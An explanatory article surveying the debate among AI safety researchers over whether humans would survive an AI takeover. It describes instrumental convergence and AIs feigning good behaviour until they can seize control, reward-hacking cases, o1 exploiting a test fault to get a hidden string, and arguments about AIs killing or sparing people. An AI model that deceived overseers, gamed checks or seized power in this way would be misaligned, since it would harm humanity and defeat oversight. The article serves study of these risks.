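# Why some AI safety researchers expect humans to survive an AI takeover and still call it urgent

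## What takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals their developers would reject gain effectively all power over the world, which no one knowingly gave them. AI safety researchers disagree about how likely this is and what would happen to the people alive at the time. Some think a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. Others think it more likely than not that some people would survive, though billions might die, and still regard preventing a takeover as one of the most pressing problems.

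Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, expect an AI takeover to kill everyone. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models on human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, expects some people to survive. So does Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their goals. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt still guesses that around half of all living people would die.

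### Why a misaligned AI might seek power

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding some results and not others, rather than writing its goals line by line, and the reward can fail to match what they wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. An AI can also pursue the wrong goal when its surroundings change. Another agent, which learned to open chests with keys, came to pursue keys as an end in themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

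Neither agent could hurt anyone. The worry about more capable systems rests on instrumental convergence, a thesis the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that some intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many different agents will probably pursue them. For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make money would both do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch them off. Humans currently control the computers and can switch the AIs off, so a capable enough AI whose goals people would reject has a reason to take that control from them, and to behave well until it can.

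Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the usefulness of power is far from enough to show that AIs will take over. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A takeover requires an AI that gives so little weight to avoiding human disempowerment that its other goals outweigh it, and Thorstad argues that the usual arguments do not show that training will produce one. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons.

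That exchange is weak evidence, since a model can accurately describe what people value without sharing those values, and Thorstad grants that a system planning to disempower humans would be unlikely to reveal it. But the point about degree is good, and it applies to survival as well as takeover, because an AI might care about people enough to let them live but not enough to leave them in charge.

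### Four outcomes

Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their collective future, whether or not they stay alive. Extinction means that every human dies. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. These can occur together or separately.

| Outcome | Takeover | Disempowerment | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
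|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize power and everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs seize power, half of humanity dies, and AIs rule the rest for good | Yes | Yes | No | Very probably |
| AIs seize power, nobody dies, and humans never again have a say in the future | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, depending on what the AIs do |
| AIs come to run business and government through lawful purchases, hiring and delegation | Disputed | Yes, once people cannot reverse it | No | Disputed |

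Extinction can also come without any takeover, for instance through a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design.

The "probably" in the last column needs an argument, because a takeover in which nobody dies does not look like a catastrophe. The best-known argument is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take. If AIs with alien goals decide what happens from now on, most of the good paths are closed, however comfortable the remaining humans are.

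One objection is that the AIs would make something good of the future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same right things. Carlsmith doubts that they do, since a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He takes more seriously the possibility that the AIs would be conscious and happy, or would share some human values, and he thinks it may one day be right for humans to share power with AIs. But he objects to humans being forced into this by accident, before they understand what is at stake.

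The definition also has a technical problem, which Carlsmith leaves open. If the value of humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, a takeover might destroy none of it, because the AIs could in principle hand everything back, just as a totalitarian regime could in principle reform itself. If it is the expected value of the future, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability, then learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would count as an existential catastrophe. Most people in the debate use a definition somewhere between the two and rely on examples.

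The case of law and commerce is harder to classify. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an economy in which the share of income that goes to human labour falls towards zero while people stay rich through investments, redistribution or a basic income. Output grows, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions, until almost all activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with people. This can happen without any AI plotting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition can drive the process. A firm that keeps its human managers loses ground to one that replaces them, so each replacement looks sensible at the time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) extends this to culture, where AI-generated material crowds out human work, and to politics, where an AI-run state might be efficient but leave citizens no way to take part.

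Greenblatt and Christiano define takeover differently. Greenblatt requires that misaligned AIs *seize* effectively all power, which excludes power they acquire by paying or trading with humans in deals they largely honour. Christiano includes any outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people failed to build ones that share their values or care a lot about helping them. If indifferent AIs slowly gained control through commerce and largely kept their bargains, Christiano would call it a takeover but Greenblatt would not. Humans would be disempowered under either definition. They might still live very well on less than one per cent of world income, or AIs might keep them poor and oppressed for ever.

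Because people could survive a takeover, estimates of takeover, existential catastrophe and extinction should differ. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to set starting probabilities from classes of events that an AI takeover or an AI-caused extinction might resemble. In this admittedly rough exercise, the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of extinction, and Freitas Groff placed existential risk somewhere between the two.

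### When a person counts as killed

Extinction is hard to define precisely because a civilisation with very advanced technology could do things to people that are not plainly either killing them or letting them live. For example, it might upload them, which means scanning their brains and running the scans as minds on a computer, while their bodies die. Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as dead unless they agreed to the upload or would be fine with it on reflection, even if they object only to what happened afterwards.

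Greenblatt also counts some alterations of a person as death. If AIs rewired everyone's brain to make them approve of AI rule, Greenblatt would count eight billion deaths, even though everyone's body would still be alive. An alteration counts if the AIs, without the person's informed consent, turn them into an extremely different person or do something they would consider about as bad as death. Greenblatt adds that people might also suffer fates as bad as death that do not count as death, so a low death toll would not guarantee a tolerable outcome.

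Greenblatt does not discuss brains that AIs preserve and later revive. The consent test could naturally be extended to them, but Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If all humans were in storage in year 300 and were revived in year 400, whether that was extinction would still depend on whether people in storage count as dead.

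The same time limit gives a clearer answer if AIs let everyone live unharmed to old age but prevent any more births. The last human would die well within 300 years as a result of the takeover, so this would be extinction even though the AIs had killed no one in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt would not call it extinction if people were well informed and free to have successors but chose not to.

Writers classify outcomes with only a few survivors differently. Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that literally everyone dies, so a small population that AIs kept in a shelter on a ruined Earth would be enough to prevent it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a looser category, in which "all or almost all humans are killed", and this would still include the outcome with people in the shelter. Two forecasters could therefore imagine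 the same future and report different probabilities that humanity "dies".

### Whose loss counts

How much these distinctions matter depends partly on ethics. On a person-affecting view, an act matters because of how it affects people who exist or will exist regardless of the act. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be a main concern in deciding what to do now, usually because the future could contain vastly more lives than the present.

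If about eight billion people are alive at the time, the first three outcomes in the table involve eight billion deaths, four billion deaths and none. On a person-affecting view these outcomes differ enormously, and the third might be acceptable if the AIs treated people well. A longtermist who expects the AIs to fill the future with things of no value will see much less difference, because nearly all the value the future could have held would be lost in all three. Thorstad lists the person-affecting view among the grounds for denying that losing the future would be a catastrophe, because if improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, their absence is no loss.

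But longtermism does not always make a takeover look worse. Some longtermists care equally about the welfare of any being that can have it, and would not call human extinction an existential catastrophe if the AIs that replaced humanity had rich and happy lives. Ord's definition allows for this, since it counts any new moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity". On a person-affecting view, the AIs' happy lives would not make up for the harm to the eight billion people alive today.

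### How the disagreement came into view

*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would kill everyone. It was published on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place. Its central argument is that researchers normally learn from failure, but a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." That standard leaves hardly any room for an AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes and then lets people live.

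Christiano (2022) replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. It began with a long list of agreements, the first being that powerful AI systems "have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". Christiano thought this might happen abruptly, like a coup, with little opportunity to resist. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI abilities would grow, how much researchers could learn from experiments beforehand, and whether AI systems could help with safety research before they became catastrophically dangerous. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was far too confident.

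The expectation that people would survive a takeover does not date from this post, which makes no such claim. Christiano came closer to making it in the discussion below the post, where he put the risk of losing control at roughly 20 per cent and the risk of extinction at "a bit less" than that. The two estimates differ only slightly, and in the same comment he wrote of a good chance that everyone dies.

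The distinction between takeover and extinction became explicit in April 2023, when Christiano tried to clarify what people meant when they asked for the probability of "a really bad outcome". Christiano distinguished dying from having a bad future, and saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction, including ones in which AI systems take over but do not kill everyone. Such a future might not be terrible in itself, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, which Christiano expected to be pretty bad on average. Christiano also distinguished dying now from dying later, since AI might kill nobody directly but speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a more destructive war, killed people soon afterwards.

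In the accompanying estimates, a takeover was about twice as likely as a takeover in which most people (more than half) die. When readers discussed the implication that many people might survive, Christiano said the chance of survival came mainly from the possibility that AI systems would care slightly about humans.

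## The argument that sparing humans would cost an AI almost nothing

Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI with total power could keep humans alive using a tiny share of its resources, so it could care about them very little and still let them live. Their argument needs two more premises: that an AI with messy, accidental values may well care about humans enough to give up that share, and that an AI that cared that much would actually do so. Critics mostly accept that the share would be tiny, but they doubt that the AI would care, or that such weak concern would change what it did.

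### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Neither camp expects an AI to spare humans if it has total power and no interest at all in whether they live. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such an AI would have a reason to kill them, because living things store energy. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. With that energy, the AI could think faster or launch space probes sooner, and so reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

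The Sun offers far more energy than the living world, but taking it would kill people too. If an AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output, the Earth would freeze. The AI could also use up the living world, as long as that yielded more energy than the AI used to gather it.

Soares adds that an AI might kill humans to protect itself. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, and the second might threaten the first. Killing them seems easier to Soares than monitoring them so closely that no clever group could ever evade detection.

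Christiano and Greenblatt accept the conclusion but expect most of these deaths to come from the very fast growth of AI-run industry. That growth could wreck the climate, or in Greenblatt's example boil the oceans, without any AI intending harm. Christiano finds this more important and easier to believe than the Dyson sphere.

An AI with modest ambitions might never expand that far. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI, and *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) uses OpenAI's model o1 to illustrate why. In a security exercise, OpenAI had asked o1 to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a second fault that gave it access to the software running the test, started a new copy of the program and made it print the string. Yudkowsky argues that training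 an AI to solve hard problems also trains it not to give up, and that a company with an easygoing AI would go on to build a more profitable one. Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If several AIs share power and only some of them want to expand, the expansion goes ahead unless the others prevent it.

Ordinary trade would not save people either. The law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country that needs 26 hours of labour to make its hot dogs and buns needs only 25 if it trades with a less productive neighbour, and the neighbour saves 5 hours out of 50. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not imply that the less productive country uses its land or sunlight better than the other would. Horses could still pull carts after the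 car arrived, but their work often didn't earn enough to pay for their hay. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart and build better trading partners from the atoms.

### What keeping people alive would cost

In a reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by not sparing humans. Nearly all of that gain would come from speed. An AI that developed as fast as possible would ruin the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable might delay it by about a month. He thinks people who expect AI to advance as explosively as Soares and Yudkowsky do should put the delay at hours or days.

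The other gains from killing humans are smaller still. Christiano considers the energy in living things negligible compared with the delay. He also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

An AI that delays loses resources because the expansion of the universe constantly carries galaxies beyond the reach of any probe. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. If a galaxy holds about a hundred billion stars, that rate implies the following losses.

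| Delay | Stars lost | Share of all reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| One day | About 800 million | About one part in 2 trillion |
| One month | 25 billion | One part in 60 billion |
| One year | 300 billion | One part in 5 billion |
| Five years | 1.5 trillion | One part in a billion |

Christiano's range therefore corresponds to a delay of between about two days and five years, and his guess of a month falls well inside it. The AI would lose more by waiting if alien civilisations were expanding towards Earth, because they would claim whatever it was slow to reach. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest such aliens are probably at least a hundred million light years away, since otherwise they would already have arrived, and he estimates that an AI that waits a year loses no more than a hundred-millionth of what it could otherwise claim. Accounting for volume growing with the cube of distance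 would roughly triple that figure.

How much an AI would give up by sparing humans depends on how people live afterwards. Greenblatt thinks it could preserve the Earth as a habitat using well under a billionth of its resources, with a delay of probably less than a year. It would give up less by moving people into shelters and then ruining the planet. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it brought people in, and then carry on, which Greenblatt expects to take less than a month if AI progress is fast. Keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth of its resources. Once the AI had spread into space, even giving humanity a whole star would be a negligible loss compared with the initial delay.

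Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks these estimates leave out risk. If the AI held off using the Earth for a year, someone might build a hostile AI or an asteroid might strike in the meantime. The AI would also have to start its expansion from a planet it could not convert into an ideal base. A commenter on Soares's post replied to the point about hostile AIs that several superintelligent guards for every living human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive, and nowhere near a trillionth of what the AI has. This reply works for an AI that has already won, but while AIs are still fighting humans or one another, a few days' lead may decide who wins, and slight care for humans may not be enough to prevent enormous numbers of deaths.

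### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources, but denies that this gives the AI any reason to do it. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI with a Dyson sphere would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a hole for the Earth's sunlight. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had a fortune of about $170 billion. The same fraction of it is about $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

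The comparison annoyed readers who pointed out that rich people do give money away, and that an AI might love humanity as parents love their children. Yudkowsky replied that he had been arguing against a claim common among effective accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. He was not saying that Arnault had never done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Even if he spent $77 each on random goals until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible goals than that.

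Yudkowsky also noted that an AI that did care about humans would not need a big solar system to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Within that scope the argument is sound, but it doesn't affect Christiano's position, which does not rely on size alone. In his own money comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. Humanity would gladly spend much more than that on protecting the environment, sparing the lives of people most of us hardly care about, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and showing respect to gods that almost nobody believes in any more. When sparing humans takes such a small share of an AI's resources, Christiano argues, its faintest preference about humans, for or against, will matter more than anything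 it could gain by killing them. The disagreement is about whether an AI would have such a preference.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, also from 2023, he argued that the wish for a universe full of varied, flourishing beings is itself a human value, which an AI would not acquire just by being intelligent. Christiano agreed, but he rejected the further conclusion that an AI would have no kindness at all, using "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what existing weak creatures want for themselves.

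Christiano's main evidence is humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans kill cows when they get something substantial out of it, but they also care a little about what cows want. Christiano is confident that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed. Humans evolved this concern without anyone intending it, so the fact that developers don't know how to align an AI doesn't show that the AI would lack kindness. Christiano also thinks messy values make a little kindness more likely. A mind with a vast number of loosely connected preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and there is hardly any selection pressure against a preference that uses a trillionth of the mind's resources.

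Human kindness is weak evidence that AIs will be kind, because humans are only one species and they chose which trait to ask about. It would be silly to argue that AIs will probably like art because humans do. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, so the question about kindness is not peculiar to humans. His reply answers the objection that people chose the question to fit the answer, but not the objection that one species is a small sample.

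As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. Humans had to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of them. They understand other people by imagining themselves in their place. They mostly lived among allies, and for various historical reasons they adopted religions and came to believe in objective morality. On this view, aliens would be unlikely to share so many accidents, and an AI trained by today's methods would almost certainly not. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. Humans might well be an extreme case if one freak event had made them kind, but ten independent causes that add together tend to average out, and other minds would have causes of their own. Yudkowsky would have to show that the human list is unusually favourable to kindness, and Christiano sees no argument for that.

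AI systems learn from human writing, developers train them to do what people like, and they work in settings where seeming kind is rewarded. Each of these pushes towards kindness at least as directly as any of the causes given for human kindness. Yudkowsky answers that training for one thing often produces another. Evolution selected humans for eating energy-rich food and having children, and humans went on to invent ice cream and condoms. An AI might similarly come to value something that resembles kindness only under training conditions. Christiano finds this inconsistent because, in Yudkowsky's own account, human kindness arose from narrow pressures and survived far outside the conditions that produced it.

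Christiano does find one argument persuasive for why AIs could end up less kind than humans. Evolution shaped human motives before humans were smart enough to see when kindness put them at a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If that training includes enough cases in which kindness is a real handicap, the AI will eventually lose it. Commercial training seems more likely to reward kindness to customers than to punish it, but an AI trained for long periods on purely competitive tasks could lose its kindness.

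The behaviour of current language models supports Christiano's argument only weakly. They are usually considerate, as one would expect from training on human text and human approval, but considerate behaviour, like GPT-4o's answer about tumours, is weak evidence of a considerate motive. Human writing also records a wide range of attitudes to outsiders, from Gandhi's to Hitler's, and an AI that absorbed a little of it need not have absorbed the kindness that would lead it to spare humans. Greenblatt claims only that a small amount of kindness could quite easily appear without any alignment work beyond what is needed to sell a product.

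If AIs design other AIs over many generations and those best at seizing resources spread fastest, competition might still eliminate even a slight concern for humans, because it distracts from that aim. Greenblatt replies that an AI that cares slightly about humans can foresee this, pursue power as single-mindedly as its rivals, and act on its kindness later, so selection would hardly weaken that kindness. The exception is an all-out race in which the AIs cannot coordinate, because saving people from boiling oceans might then take more resources than a slightly kind AI could spare.

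### Caring about people or about something better

Even an AI that cared about something like humans might not want to keep existing humans alive. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something vaguely human. He expects such an AI to build an optimised imitation of humanity, which he does not count as survival.

Soares doubts that humans themselves have the plain kindness Christiano attributes to them. He might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead raise the fish to a higher form of life and teach them the meaning of friendship. Even a preference that is cheap to satisfy can go unsatisfied if there is a better use for the same money. Similarly, someone who saved the environment to enjoy it might end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the landscape to human taste, until little of the original was left.

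There are also many ways to give weak creatures what they want, and most of them could go badly. An AI might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived their own requests. It would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. People with muddled preferences might agree to a series of changes, one at a time, and become something they would have rejected at the start. Soares thinks an AI could solve these problems the way humans would like if it wanted to, but that it is unlikely to end up caring in exactly that way.

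Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound far more difficult than it is. If people offered to help some creatures and the creatures hated the idea, most people would try something else. People can tell that a creature does not want to die without a complete theory of what it would want after ideal reflection. He concedes that the exact amount of kindness matters. An AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to humans might store their minds and run them later, but if it devoted a billionth, he sees no need for anyone to die.

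Habryka worries that even if an AI misunderstood no one, the idea of being kind to "existing weak agents" might stop making sense to it as it came to understand the world better. People once took great care to please the gods in the sky and the spirits that made crops grow. Most of their descendants stopped without feeling that they were becoming cruel, because the idea of a god no longer matched anything they cared about. The concepts "human" and "preference" might likewise stop matching anything an AI cared about. The AI might also decide that the beings alive when it took over deserved no more consideration than those who could exist in their place. Habryka expects to reach a similar view after enough reflection.

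Greenblatt replies that if reflection worked this way, humans who thought for long enough would also choose to end the human race and use its resources for something else. Greenblatt finds that hard to believe, at least if the people who would die want to go on living. The reply is strong against the claim that reflection destroys kindness in all minds, but weaker against the claim that it takes different minds in different directions, which is closer to what Habryka says.

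The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them. Greenblatt would count many such alterations as deaths.

### A preference too weak to act on

An agent that cares a little about something may still devote nothing to it. One of Greenblatt's critics gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys peaches every time, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued humanity a hundredth as much as the best alternative use of the same resources would never spare humanity.

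Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and can reach an amount *R*. Keeping humans alive means giving up a fraction *c* of *R*, and is worth as much to the AI as an amount *V* of resources. The AI will spare humans only if *V* is greater than *c* × *R*. At Ord's rate, with a delay of one month, *c* × *R* is about 25 billion stars. If *V* is fixed at, say, the value of a few thousand stars, the AI lets everyone die, even though *c* is tiny. The amount it would have to give up grows with the size of the reachable universe.

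Greenblatt agrees that some AIs would reason this way. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would have no reason to favour creatures that were already using some of it. But Greenblatt uses "slight care" to mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources when the choice comes up, however rich one turns out to be. Humans often have this kind of concern. Even people with fairly utilitarian views probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out an alien species for its planet if sparing the aliens took so small a share of their resources.

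This answer makes it safer to assume that sparing humans would take little of an AI's resources, but it requires a stronger assumption about how the AI cares for them. Its care must either grow with its wealth or work as a rule against killing people, one it doesn't reconsider whenever sparing them would mean giving up more stars. Human morality contains such rules, and an AI trained on human writing might pick one up. The critic thinks this is a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score. It is not known which description would fit an AI that took over, but the more its values resemble a single quantity to be maximised, the worse the prospects for humans.

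Weak preferences can also do harm. An AI that acts on a weak preference to preserve the Earth may also act on a weak preference to redesign it. It might want to make the planet more beautiful, fill it with a different kind of intelligent life, or, in one of Christiano's examples, turn it into a giant data centre. Greenblatt accepts that such motives could arise but points out that an AI could satisfy many of them, even those that destroy the planet, and still house people elsewhere.

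### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them if someone else would give it something it wanted in return. In the simplest case, which needs no unusual theory, the AI spreads through space and meets aliens, some of whom would trade for living humans or stored copies of their brains. Most aliens might have no interest in humanity, but if there are many civilisations, only a few have to care. Storing the copies takes so few resources that a far-sighted AI might do it just in case. Greenblatt gives this and other forms of trade somewhat more weight than the AI's own kindness.

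Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out such a sale, and Yudkowsky has himself mentioned that AIs might sell stored humans to aliens a billion years from now. But they do not find this very reassuring. The copies might wake up in a zoo, or the buyers might alter them first, and Soares says most people would describe what had happened to their bodies as death.

Other arguments rely on acausal trade, in which two agents who cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. For example, humans who had aligned their AI in one part of reality might devote some of their resources to the goals of AIs that had taken over elsewhere. An AI that had taken over would have a reason to treat its humans well if it predicted that this help depended on how it treated them.

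Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on similarity between agents instead of prediction. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents that reason much like the AI. When the AI decides to give some weight to others' values, it learns that those agents have probably done the same, and some of them will be able to advance the AI's own goals. Christiano thinks ECL alone might lead an AI to care a tiny bit about anything that matters a great deal to evolved civilisations. Soares has said that ECL looks like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he examines it closely.

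His fullest argument against such hopes is *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). It concerns logical decision theory, a family of theories about how an agent should choose. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other people's predictions of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. An agent that follows logical decision theory cooperates with an exact copy of itself because the copy will make the same choice. Some people had concluded that such agents are friendly, and that a superintelligence of this type might leave humanity a few stars.

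Soares answers that these agents cooperate only when cooperation gets them more of what they want. They would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock will do the same thing either way. Humans who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its side of a bargain are like that rock. To be real trading partners, they would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to release it if it would keep the bargain and confine it otherwise. An AI that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to look honest. People who could understand an AI's mind that well could probably build one that was on their side to begin with, and would not need to bargain.

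In Soares's view, asking for less does not solve this problem. He estimates that a single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so the AI would set one aside for humans unless it was extremely sure that they had not made their decision depend on its own. But that much certainty takes only about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, and a superintelligence that could study its makers in detail should be able to get it.

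*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that nobody could punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to spend "a substantial fraction of the universe" on humans. This is a good reason not to rely on deals made before a takeover. It is a weaker objection to Christiano and Greenblatt, whose argument doesn't depend on a promise and requires the AI to spend much less than that.

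### An AI that might be in a simulation

Matolcsi thought that Soares had refuted only the weak forms of the argument, and set out a stronger one. In it, humans somewhere align a superintelligence and come to control a large part of the universe. They then use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI, in enough detail that a young AI inside could not tell the simulation from reality. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. If it makes itself permanently unable to harm humans and leaves them free on their Earth, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.

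An AI that takes over the real world cannot be sure it is not in one of these tests. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and assigns probability *p* to being in a simulation. If it spares the Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not. It should therefore spare the Earth if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above one in eleven. If sparing the Earth also delays the AI, so that it loses more than one planet, the simulators can raise the reward. Matolcsi suggests a reward of about a ten-millionth of their resources, ten times his upper estimate of what the AI would lose from a year's delay.

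In 2022 Soares considered a simulation scheme in which humans rewarded the AI out of whatever it had given them. An AI that handed over half the reachable universe and got back one per cent of the total would have only 51 per cent, so it would obviously keep everything instead. Matolcsi avoids this problem by having humans draw the reward from worlds in which they won, and by asking for one planet instead of half the universe. He also rules out threatening the AI with punishment, partly on moral grounds and partly because Soares may be right that a clever AI would ignore threats.

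Soares objected that the surviving civilisations might have too few resources to rescue the others. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches that are all real. If a civilisation about to fail could have been saved only by 75 independent quantum coincidences, each with even odds, then about one branch in 2⁷⁵, or one in 40 billion trillion, survives. Even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they could not secure a single star for all the others. Including branches that split off earlier adds more survivors, but they have many more doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose this one.

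Matolcsi found it implausible that the outcome could be nearly fixed only a few years in advance, since a war over Taiwan or a key researcher's illness might change it. He added that if it were, Soares's own work on AI safety could hardly make a difference. Soares answered that people who are uncertain which outcome is fixed can still have good reason to work for the better one.

The two then tried to agree on the terms of a bet, and Soares conceded part of his argument in the process. He had argued that simulators would waste most of their effort on imaginary civilisations because they could not identify the ones that had really existed. Matolcsi persuaded him otherwise. Simulators could, for instance, look for real young species in their region of space and step in when one was about to release a misaligned AI. Soares also accepted that the share of aliens who would rescue others as part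 of a mutual bargain, and not on a whim, was not vanishingly small. He still thought that the scheme amounted in practice to a sale to aliens, and that the resulting future would more likely be weird than nice.

Several other things could go wrong, many of which Matolcsi lists himself. The AI might not take the idea of simulators seriously. It might think of so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it ignored them all. It might want something so repugnant that decent simulators would refuse to provide it. After taking over, it could also run its own simulations that rewarded young AIs for ignoring humans, though Matolcsi expects people to outbid it, since they would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth.

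Humans who came through safely might also change their minds about the bargain, which would have them give up ten planets to save one in a world they would never see. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximize happiness, and he wanted to commit to it in advance because he feared his future self would no longer care. Critics in the discussion replied that people today can't bind their future selves, just as a child can't oblige the adult it becomes to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep the promise if it involved only a hundred-millionth of the fortune.

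Habryka's objection applies even if the scheme works. Humans can only offer planets from worlds in which they solved alignment, so trade can spread the benefits of solving it but can't replace solving it. The more likely humans are to succeed, the more they have to offer, and the best thing to do now is the same as if no such trade were possible. Matolcsi largely agreed, and never claimed that his proposal made it safe to build an unaligned AI.

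Greenblatt thinks trade and slight kindness make people considerably more likely to survive a takeover, and has argued at length with those who dismiss these factors. But Greenblatt gave a first rough estimate of their effect in the discussion of Soares's post, and added that it seemed "totally insane to depend on this or think that this makes the situation ok".

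## How many people a takeover is expected to kill

In April 2023 Christiano gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of one. He therefore thought a takeover would have about an even chance of killing most people. He gave another 9 per cent chance that most people would die for some other reason within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 15 per cent chance of other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia. Including takeover, he saw a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in those ten years.

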